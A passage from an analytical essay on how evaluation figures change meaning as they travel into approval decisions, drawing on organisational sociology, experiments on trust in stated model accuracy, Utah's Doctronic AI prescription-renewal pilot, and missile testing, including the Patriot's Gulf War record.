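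Following every procedure exactly could interfere with the work, so organisations let what they do differ from what their procedures say. People inside and outside the organisation assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job, instead of inspecting the work. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies in which endorsements and ties to other organisations raised the survival rates of non-profits in Toronto. This is decent evidence that legitimacy helps organisations survive, but it cannot show that the procedures they adopted were useless.

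The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument, mainly about Britain, in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work but seldom examine the work itself. The public is reassured to learn that somebody is checking. Audits do sometimes change the work, by pushing people to produce what auditors can easily check.

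Porter's account of American company audits helps explain why an auditor would not give an opinion. Legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading, so an expert's opinion of a firm's health would often help investors. But auditors would find it awkward to announce that a client is close to bankruptcy, and investors could sue them over a favourable opinion that proved wrong. Regulators also pressed for standard categories. In the 1920s and 1930s leading accountants argued that figures alone were never informative enough and that the public should rely on professional judgement, but they largely lost the argument. An outside evaluator working for an AI company has some of the same reasons to report a score without giving an opinion of the model.

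If Meyer and Rowan's theory is right, organisations in the same field will adopt the same well-known benchmarks whether or not these suit their own uses, and a poor result will change little in practice. If Power's is right, an approving body will ask whether the developer has a documented testing process more often than whether the tests resemble the planned use. One way to check whether a score was there for reassurance is to ask whether anybody would have cancelled the purchase if the score had been ten points lower.

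These two theories predict that people will avoid looking closely, whereas in Porter's account hostile outsiders insist on it. Each view can be right about different decisions. The railways had money at stake and could pay people to read the Corps's figures, while many approvals have no such opponent.

Acceptance can also spread beyond the thing that passed the test. Deephouse and colleagues describe sociologist Hayagreeva Rao's study of endurance contests in the early car industry. Finishing and winning these contests built legitimacy for the successful companies and for the whole industry. A win was reasonable evidence about the winning car and much weaker evidence about cars from other factories, but the public became more willing to accept those too.

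### How people respond to a stated accuracy

A model's stated accuracy can affect how much individuals rely on it. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked lay people to make predictions, showed them a model's predictions and let them revise their answers. They varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants saw in practice. Both affected how often people switched to the model's answer, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the accuracy they saw.

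*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a machine's predictions. Trust in the machine generally fell as its stated accuracy fell, but participants who read that it was 50 per cent accurate still trusted it more than participants who read no figure. If half the reviews are fake, a coin toss would be just as accurate. The effect almost vanished when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, meaning how many answers out of a given number are right. Vendors could add such an explanation to their brochures at little cost.

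*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later experiment on deceptive text, found that guidelines together with a statement of the machine's accuracy did not significantly raise trust. People did trust the machine's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the later experiment combined the accuracy statement with guidelines, and a difference that is not significant may still exist.

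People's experience of a system seems to matter at least as much as what they read about it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time, with explanations that varied in how faithfully they reflected the way the classifiers worked. The researchers measured trust by how far people changed their answers towards the classifier's and away from the truth. On this measure, every version of a more accurate classifier ranked above every version of a less accurate one. For the most accurate classifier, self-reported trust averaged 2.7 whether the explanations were faithful or unfaithful.

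*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. Whether they maintained or increased their planned reliance on the tool was related to how accurate they thought its estimate and their own expectations had been. Their trust score had no significant effect. People can evidently rely on a tool for its results without trusting it much.

More reliance is not always a mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calculates a baseline for experiments like these. It adds up the payoff from following the human's answer in every trial, does the same for the AI's answer, and takes the larger total:

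$$R_\varnothing = \max\{\text{payoff}_0, \text{payoff}_1\}$$

Here 0 means always following the human and 1 means always following the AI. Suppose each right answer earns a point, and in 100 cases the human gets 60 right and the AI 70. The baseline is 70. If a stated accuracy persuades people to follow the AI every time, they score ten points more than they would by always following the human, even if they misunderstand the figure. On another 100 cases where the AI gets only 50 right and the human still gets 60, they score ten points less by always following the AI.

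The participants in these experiments were lay people and drivers, not officials or buyers. An official has advisers and more time, and might recognise that a 50 per cent figure is meaningless. But drivers find out each day what they earned, while an official approving a system for future use often has only the stated figure to go on. Unlike the drivers, the official also has a reason to want a figure, since someone may later ask for the grounds of the decision.

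### The case for deciding by numbers

Besides giving institutions cover for their decisions, rules and published figures limit what powerful people can do. An official who must show a ratio above one, or a score above a threshold, cannot simply reward a friend. Numbers also help people from outside the governing class to hold office. The nineteenth-century French social researcher Frédéric Le Play thought that states with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics, because its members had learned to govern from childhood. Newcomers could use statistics to make up for not having that training. Le Play considered this a poor substitute for deep understanding, though a democrat might well prefer it.

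Outsiders can also contest a published number more easily than a private judgement. The railways knew what to attack because the Corps had written down its assumptions. Ravetz contrasts this with Britain's closed and informal style of regulation, and blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including a failure to set up a database of affected cattle and herds. Without such records, outsiders had much less evidence to challenge the government's assurances.

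Numbers can also improve decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would break parole or do well at university. In nearly all of about 20 studies, the formulas did as well as the experts or better. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Many of the comparisons were close, but experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. One reason formulas do well is that they always give the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may be tired or give too much weight to a vivid detail.

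The case for using scores is strong, because an institution that throws out a mediocre score and goes back to an experienced person's impression will often make worse decisions and find it harder to notice that they are worse.

### Where the defence stops

Contesting a number takes money and expertise. The railways and electricity companies had both, but a patient or a benefit claimant rarely does. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, Branford and Kraft argue that AI benchmarks give power to those who set them and to the laboratories that can afford to win. On their view, small laboratories work to improve scores on tests that others chose, and large companies are best placed to turn the gains into products. Researchers who lack computing power, or who work on languages that the main benchmarks neglect, get little recognition. Tests written mostly at elite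 Western institutions are treated as tests of knowledge in general. Members of the public can't audit any of this, so they have to accept the scores as given.

Branford and Kraft point to two cases in which a company had unusual control over its own results. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept their partnership secret until the model's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. The second case is Meta's, whose former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

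Two cases do not show that such conduct is common, and Branford and Kraft grant that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove. Their main claim is that many individually defensible choices add up to an unfair system, which could be true without widespread misconduct. They do not measure how much anyone loses by this, and it is not obvious that small laboratories would do better without public benchmarks. Buyers would then have little to go on besides reputation and marketing, which large companies can also afford. The argument is more convincing about the public, because only people who can obtain the test's details and know what to ask can contest a published score.

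There are also objections that an institution cannot answer with a score. Deephouse and colleagues repeat a distinction between performance challenges, which accuse an organisation of failing at its task, and value challenges, which question whether it should be doing the task at all. High accuracy is a good reply to a performance challenge, but not to a resident who objects to the police identifying everyone who walks down a street, and who might object more if the software worked perfectly.

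The studies in Meehl's comparison checked formulas and experts against what actually happened to the parolees or students in question, so they support less than people sometimes suppose. A hospital has evidence of that kind if it compares a program with its own doctors on its own patients and follows up the results. A hospital that relies on a score from elsewhere lacks that evidence, and someone there has to judge, without a formula, whether its patients are enough like those in the original test for the score to carry over. Such judgements are usually not checked against outcomes, and Meehl's findings give no reason to think that experts make them well.

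## How a score changes meaning on its way to an approval

Unlike a hospital that asks whether its patients resemble those in a test, officials often don't know which test a score came from. By the time the score reaches them, it has been through a proposal, a press release and a briefing, and somebody may have described it differently each time. Reinterpretation, a change in what people take a number to show without new evidence, is easy to miss because the number stays the same.

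The table sets out six kinds, with the railway's crack-finding program as the example. The program classified 88 of 100 welds correctly and raised an alert for 16 of the 20 cracked ones.

| What changes | Example | Test for spotting it |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the measure | "88 per cent accurate" becomes "finds 88 per cent of cracks". The true figure is 80. | Put the calculation back in place of the name. Is the sentence still true? |
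| The task | A program that finds cracks becomes one that predicts which welds will break. | Does the system get the same input and have to give the same kind of answer? |
| The population or setting | A result for clean welds in a workshop becomes a result for bridges in winter. | Could the test cases have come from the place of use? |
| The threshold | The railway raises the threshold to reduce false alerts but still quotes the old sensitivity. | Is the system running at the setting that produced the score? |
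| A fault that nobody found | "It misread no bridge welds" becomes "it reads bridge welds reliably". The test had two of them. | If the fault existed, how likely was the test to reveal it? |
| Part and whole | The program's score becomes the score of the railway's inspections, inspectors included. | Did the same people and machines do the work in the test? |

Each change relies on an unstated assumption that the result transfers to the new setting. The new interpretation may still be correct. The program might work on bridges in winter, and a trial there could show that it does.

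All six kinds appear in the case of an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Its developer, the New York company Doctronic, gave the state a figure of 99.2 per cent.

### The study behind the figure

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, who all own shares in the company, compared the chatbot with human clinicians on 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, the chatbot questioned the patient by text, then wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician saw the same patient by video and wrote a second note. Another language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, compared the two notes and judged the treatment plans compatible in 496 of the 500 pairs (99.2 per cent).

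How much this shows depends on what counted as compatible. The judge's instructions, which the preprint includes in full, are generous. Two plans pass if their core approach is similar, even if they name different drugs at different doses, such as ibuprofen in one and naproxen in the other. A plan may add a test that the other leaves out. It also passes if it contains everything important in the other plan and more, which makes it easier for a long plan to match a short one. One patient had a sore throat with a white coating. The chatbot suggested an antifungal if she had thrush and penicillin if she had strep throat, and the clinician prescribed the antifungal. These rules are sensible for judging whether two clinicians would handle a new complaint in roughly the same way, but they are a poor check on a refill, where the exact drug and dose matter.

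The judge also made mistakes, and not all of them favoured the company. In one pair, the judge labelled the plans incompatible even though both notes recorded a suspected narrowed gullet, a request for an endoscopy and a decision to keep the patient on acid-reducing medicine.

A bigger problem is that the clinicians had received the chatbot's note before they saw the patient. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn the clinicians towards the chatbot's view. In one of their printed examples, the chatbot assessed a woman's sore throat as probably viral and proposed antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the woman for it. Under "Plan" the clinician wrote, "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient," apparently referring to the chatbot's note. The judge found the two plans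 compatible, which was hard to avoid if one referred to the other. Agreement of this kind cannot show what the clinician would have done without the note. The study also doesn't report how often the same judge would find two clinicians working separately in agreement.

The leading diagnoses matched in 405 cases, or 81 per cent. Only four pairs of plans failed, so at least 91 pairs passed even though the judge rated their leading diagnoses as different. Many illnesses call for the same treatment, so a different diagnosis does not necessarily make the plan wrong. A physician who reviewed the mismatches found 36 in which the two notes gave the same diagnosis in different words. Counting these as matches would raise the figure to about 88 per cent, so the 81 per cent probably understates the agreement on diagnosis. The same physician preferred the chatbot's reasoning in 35 cases and the clinician's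 in nine, though the chatbot's notes were recognisable by their style. The 99.2 per cent agreement on plans comes from the more forgiving of the two measures.

The judge also rated how similarly a physician would understand the patient from each note, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.1, and the judge's instructions describe scores of 4 to 6 as moderate differences and 7 to 9 as very close alignment. This rating covers the whole note, not just the treatment, so it doesn't contradict the 99.2 per cent figure. But someone who hears that an AI matched doctors 99 per cent of the time would be unlikely to expect an average of 6.1.

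Nobody followed the patients to find out whether they got better. If the chatbot and the clinician made the same mistake, the study counted it as a success. Roughly, the figure supports the claim that in one week of urgent care, the chatbot's draft plan rarely conflicted with the plan of a clinician who had been sent the draft.

### From agreement to accuracy

The description of the measure already changes within the preprint. Hayat and colleagues call the 496 plans "guideline-concordant", although the judge's printed instructions don't include comparing a plan with a guideline. In their discussion they write that Doctronic can produce an accurate diagnosis and a safe plan "in virtually all cases", but later, under limitations, they write that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy."

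Doctronic's proposal to the state does not include the warning. The proposal is part of the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It presents the study as proof of the "tremendous potential and accuracy of our model". It gives both the 81 and the 99.2 per cent figures and correctly says that the plans "aligned", but it omits that the clinicians had the chatbot's notes and that a language model did the judging. Doctronic did attach a copy of the study, so officials could have read the limitations there.

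When the pilot became public in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported that the data shared with Utah regulators came from 500 urgent-care cases. Its list of key points gave the company's claim that the system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, without mentioning those cases. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) paraphrases a spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce as saying that the AI's "prescription recommendations" matched those of doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases. The spokesperson may have put it more carefully, but in an article about prescription renewals, the paraphrase reads as if somebody had tested the system on renewals.

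### A different task

Doctronic and Utah signed the contract in October 2025, and renewals began in December. The state agreed that for 12 months it would not enforce some of the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The contract lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

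A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. Then it either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

In the urgent-care study, the chatbot had to work out what to do about a new complaint. In a renewal, a doctor has already chosen the drug, and the system has to notice any reason to stop or change it. Renewals can go wrong in ways that the urgent-care study would not reveal, even though they may well be the easier task. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the Stanford physician N. Lance Downing says: "I don't think this is necessarily a risky or even impressive task."

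The study's patients also differed from those in the pilot. Their most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and ordinary high blood pressure was the main diagnosis in only nine of the 500 visits. About half had two or more chronic conditions, so the study did include people like those in the pilot, but it didn't score the chatbot on whether they should stay on their regular tablets.

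The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later explained why this matters in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), which considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' full medical records, as critics had asked. One reply to the critics was that emergency and urgent-care clinicians often prescribe without full records. The office accepted this only in part, because those clinicians can examine or at least observe the patient, and they mostly treat short illnesses. In chronic care, whether a dose is still right depends on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood, which neither a pharmacy record nor a single chat reliably captures. The office was comparing ways of prescribing, not test results, but its argument applies just as well to an urgent-care score quoted in support of chronic-care renewals.

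Doctronic's proposal also suggests that the study had not already validated the company's AI on prescription refills. One paragraph after giving the 99.2 per cent figure, it says that the pilot "aims to validate" the AI for that use.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97 per cent of the recommendations. The AI passed the remaining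 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who thought this appropriate in 69 per cent of them and overly cautious in the rest.

The next table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests. It does not show the actual size of the pilot, which Fierce Healthcare describes as small.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
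| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought this right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Data from the same five months can therefore yield at least three figures. The first physician agreed with what the AI did in 848 of 1,000 requests, or about 85 per cent, and with 91 per cent of the renewals it recommended. At least one of two physicians agreed with 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. All three figures are correct, but quoting the last as "physicians agreed 97 per cent of the time" omits that it covers only recommended renewals and requires only one of the two physicians to agree.

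The 97 per cent also comes from a one-sided procedure. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the second physician had decided each case by tossing a coin, the result would still have been 95.5 per cent. If the second physician had also checked the approved cases and questioned 9 per cent of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83 per cent of the recommendations.

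The higher figure has some merit. A physician who asks for a blood test has not found that the renewal was wrong, and doctors disagree with each other, not only with machines. In most of the questioned cases, the second physician thought the extra information unnecessary. A fairer way to allow for disagreement between doctors would be to have two physicians review the same sample independently and report how often they agree. If they agreed on 91 per cent of cases, the AI's 91 per cent would look very good.

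Under the contract, Doctronic will measure how often physicians agree with its AI, but the contract sets no minimum score. If the state later decided that 95 per cent was enough, whether the system passed would depend on which of the two figures the state used.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the original 99.2 per cent, because both the task and the judge changed. The original judge was a language model comparing two plans, while the later judge was a physician checking one decision. Nobody can say how much of the gap is due to each change.

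The pilot also shares a weakness with the study. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a fall or a new symptom, the physician might never learn of it and would agree with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review. The review would be most useful if it included contacting some of the patients directly.

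The approval threshold may change next. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, in response to cases where physicians thought it was overly cautious. The 91 per cent agreement applies to the cautious setting. A less cautious system would approve more borderline cases, which physicians are most likely to question, so the company would need to measure agreement again. The state's office seems aware of the risk, and wrote in the data sheet that less caution could eventually improve access to care, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen."

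### A safe program or a safe AI

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that without that decision patients may stay on an outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

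The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also described three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check a random sample. They wrote that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because it was still in its first phase.

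This is quite a strong answer to a demand for immediate suspension, because a patient whose renewal a physician has approved is in much the same position as any other patient. But the claim is about the AI and the physician together, and the third phase would remove the physician from most decisions. If the combination is safe, that may be because the AI is excellent or because physicians are catching its errors. The rate at which physicians disagree with the AI helps to distinguish these explanations, and the state did invite the board to examine those rates.

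The safety record needs the same care. About three months in, the state's AI office announced on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It added that firm conclusions would take more time and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a physician checked every request, a dangerous recommendation would normally be recorded as a disagreement, not an incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tried to break the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

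Small numbers make a clean record weaker evidence still. If a fault occurs in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

The contract sets the first phase at 250 patients. If each makes one request, a fault that affects one patient in 100 would have an 8 per cent chance of not appearing. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is 78 per cent. Hayat and colleagues accounted for this in their own study. They found no case in which the chatbot had invented a diagnosis or treatment, but reported that the true rate could still be as high as 0.7 per cent. The company's proposal states that no such errors occurred but omits the 0.7 per cent figure.

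The later phases would supply more cases, but the number depends on the review rules. Under the contract, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and then 5 to 10 per cent each month. Fierce Healthcare reports that only 10 per cent of cases are checked in the second phase. The contract allows the office to change the procedure in writing. If it has made that change, physicians will review far fewer of the system's first unsupervised decisions.

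### What the critics and the state disagree about

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, commented on the five-month results in a June letter to the board. It wrote that rates of agreement "do not, standing alone, establish" that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, could inflate the agreement rates.

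Some of the board's objections would remain even if the agreement rate were better. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the work had started from "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June. Another complaint was about consultation, because other doctors had reviewed the plan but the board had not. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor. Only 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, but those present at the May meeting voted unanimously to ratify it, according to that meeting's minutes. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

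The state's best argument is that the alternatives to an AI renewal also carry risks. In its May memorandum, the state notes that busy clinics often approve refills in batches, with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If the choice is between an AI renewal and no medicine, a system with some errors could easily be safer. The pilot has not yet measured how often that is the choice in Utah.

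The argument from the drug list is weaker. In the memorandum, the office argues that full medical records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet a few pages later, after criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, it proposes requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. All five drugs were on the original list, which evidently did not exclude every drug that needs monitoring.

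### How far the number carried the decision

The study clearly helped Doctronic get the state's attention. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, recalled in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026) that when the company approached the state, "they had these statistics on how good their product had been." Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the data convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and "also impressed" the Department of Commerce. There was little other evidence. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the evidence from before the launch as limited.

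Officials did not treat the 99.2 per cent as conclusive. They had outside clinicians shorten the drug list, required physicians to review every early renewal, and kept the power to end the pilot at any time. The contract states that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. In May the office wrote that the safety of such renewals in real patients "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". The office argued for continuing the pilot on the grounds of access to care, the habits of ordinary clinics and the value of the data, without mentioning the 99.2 per cent.

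The score seems to have got Doctronic from an idea to a supervised trial, which is about as much as a study of this kind should justify. The company would probably have got there with a somewhat lower score, since refills look fairly low-risk and Utah's lawmakers had set up the office to run such experiments. The harder decision is whether to let the system work without a physician's prior approval. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, though Perrone reports that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

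That decision will rest on the pilot's own figures, which are much better evidence about refills than the urgent-care study. But Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, already hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and expects AI prescribing for strep throat and urinary infections soon. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, thinks most of the drugs in the pilot are low-risk, but in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* she warns that approving one use of AI in healthcare quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first intended. A regulator elsewhere may soon hear that physicians agreed with the system 97 per cent of the time, and will have to find out which physicians, about which drugs, and at which setting.

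## Is the test like the use? Missiles and AI targeting

A regulator who doubts a figure for prescription refills can try the system on more patients, but armed forces often can't do anything comparable. No country has fired an intercontinental nuclear missile in war, so every figure for the accuracy of one comes from tests, and a general who relies on that figure has to accept that the tests were enough like a war. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, calls such decisions "judgements of similarity", an idea he takes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Making one means accepting a transfer assumption. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the weapon because only one of them thinks the tests resembled its use.

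The sociologist Trevor Pinch generalised the point in a 1993 essay on testing. He argued that engineers project from the test to the use, and that the projection holds only for people who accept that the two are similar. An opponent can always point to a difference, and more tests of the same kind can't show whether that difference matters.

### The accuracy of nuclear missiles

The US Air Force tests its Minuteman missiles by firing them from Vandenberg in California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a nuclear war, the missiles would fly from silos on the northern plains across the Arctic. MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), describes how critics pointed to this and other differences between the tests and wartime use. Before a test, crews took a missile out of its silo, shipped it to California and fitted instruments in place of the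 warhead. Gravity also varies slightly from place to place, and the guidance system has to allow for these variations along a route that no test has followed.

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of a circle that contains half the impacts. If the impacts scatter evenly in all directions, following the usual bell curve, the share that land within a distance r of their own centre is

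$$P(r) = 1 - 2^{-(r/\text{CEP})^2}$$

The formula measures scatter around the average point of impact, which may not be the target. If a hypothetical missile has a CEP of 200 metres and its average impact is on the target, half the warheads land within 200 metres of the target. If an error in the gravity map moves the average impact 300 metres to one side, only about 16 per cent do, although the scatter is unchanged. Critics of the missiles argued that firing at Kwajalein could reveal and correct such an offset for Kwajalein, but not for Russia. Defenders replied that satellites had mapped the earth's gravity well enough to correct for the northern route. They may well have been right, but their case depended on a theory of gravity and guidance as much as on the test results.

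### Who doubts the figures

According to MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, people who produce the figures on a technology have doubts because they know what went into the figures. People who use the figures and are committed to the programme have the fewest doubts, while those who are hostile to the programme or want a different one have the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit at the bottom of a trough. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it.

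Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, belonged to the hostile group. He favoured bombers and made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue. A reading-group blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), uses him to make a fair criticism of the graph. The graph's horizontal axis is supposed to measure distance from the technical work, but Goldwater's doubts had more to do with which weapons he wanted to buy. The axis mixes knowledge with politics, so the trough is better read as a sketch than as a measured curve.

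The insiders' doubts are easier to document. In *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), designers of nuclear weapons stress that knowledge of how the weapons perform depends on human judgement as well as hard data and established theory. MacKenzie adds that they may have had their own reasons for saying so. An obvious one is that a need for judgement would make the designers indispensable.

Officials who authorise a weapon are often committed to using figures that somebody else produced. If MacKenzie is right, they tend to be more certain of those figures than the engineers who calculated them. They could correct for this with little effort by asking the engineers what worries them.

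### The Patriot in the Gulf War

Combat should settle whether a missile's tests resemble its use, because combat is the use. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that crews launched one or more US Patriot missiles to intercept each of about 44 Scuds. The US Army put the overall success rate at 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992.

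The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon, and the Army adapted it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range missiles. Iraq also altered its Scuds, lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 to 300 kg to double the range. The modified missile came down faster than the original and typically broke up, so the warhead fell ahead of a stream of debris. At least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

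Another difference between test and war, how long the computer had been switched on, was harder to foresee. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery that should have defended them never fired, and MacKenzie traces the failure to an error of 0.0001 per cent in the way the software represented time. Such an error is harmless for a few hours, but the battery had been running for about 100, long enough for the clock to drift by roughly a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the next day.

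Counting the Patriot's successes was as hard as predicting them. Most units had no data recorders running, apparently because the Army feared that recorders might cause malfunctions. The kill records from the Patriot's own computer were unreliable, because the fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a Scud and the system would still record a kill.

The Army also relied on a spreadsheet and a survey of damage on the ground. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined both. An officer had compiled the spreadsheet from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed, and told the auditors that he had never meant it as an analysis. In several entries, crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. One engineer conducted the survey over 24 days in Saudi Arabia, and often reached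 a crater after somebody had filled it in. The survey covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. GAO's April 1992 testimony to Congress, *Operation Desert Storm*, found that the survey counted a Scud as destroyed unless someone had found warhead damage on the ground, even though some units had not looked for any.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, defended the survey's reasoning to Congress. He said a Scud warhead could demolish most houses, so if dozens had fallen on inhabited areas without catastrophic damage, something must have been stopping them. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed with warheads that failed to explode or only partly burned. When this happened to a Scud that a Patriot had engaged, the Army could count it as a success.

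### Nine per cent of what?

In April 1992 the Army told Congress that Patriots had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 40 per cent of the Scuds they engaged in Israel and 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia. That is about 26 of 44 engagements (about 16 in Israel and 28 in Saudi Arabia), or 59 per cent. The Army had high confidence that it had destroyed the warhead in only about 11 engagements. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed those 11 and found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about four.

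| Figure | What it counts | Engagements, out of about 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 per cent | Successes by the Army's definition | 26 |
| 25 per cent | Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence | 11 |
| 9 per cent | Warhead kills for which GAO found strong evidence | 4 |

The House committee soon treated the 9 per cent as a hit rate, writing that a strong case could be made that Patriots "hit only 9 percent of the Scud warheads engaged". It added that, on weaker evidence, they might have hit more. But GAO had counted the engagements with strong evidence of a kill, and the other 40 were not all misses. Collins and Pinch warn against this reading in *The Golem at Large*. They write that the low figures show how many kills people can be confident of, and that the true number may be higher.

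This reinterpretation resembled the one that treated Doctronic's agreement rate as accuracy, but it counted against the weapon. The Army and its critics each filled gaps in the records with the answer they already favoured. The Army had treated missing evidence of damage as a success, and its critics treated missing evidence of a kill as a failure.

The report's summary is also inconsistent about the denominator, giving the 9 per cent in one place as a share of Patriot launches and in another as a share of "the engagements that the Army believes resulted in warhead kills". Nine per cent of 158 launches would be 14 kills, and 9 per cent of the Army's 11 high-confidence kills would be one. Sullivan and colleagues' count of four fits only if the denominator is all 44 engagements.

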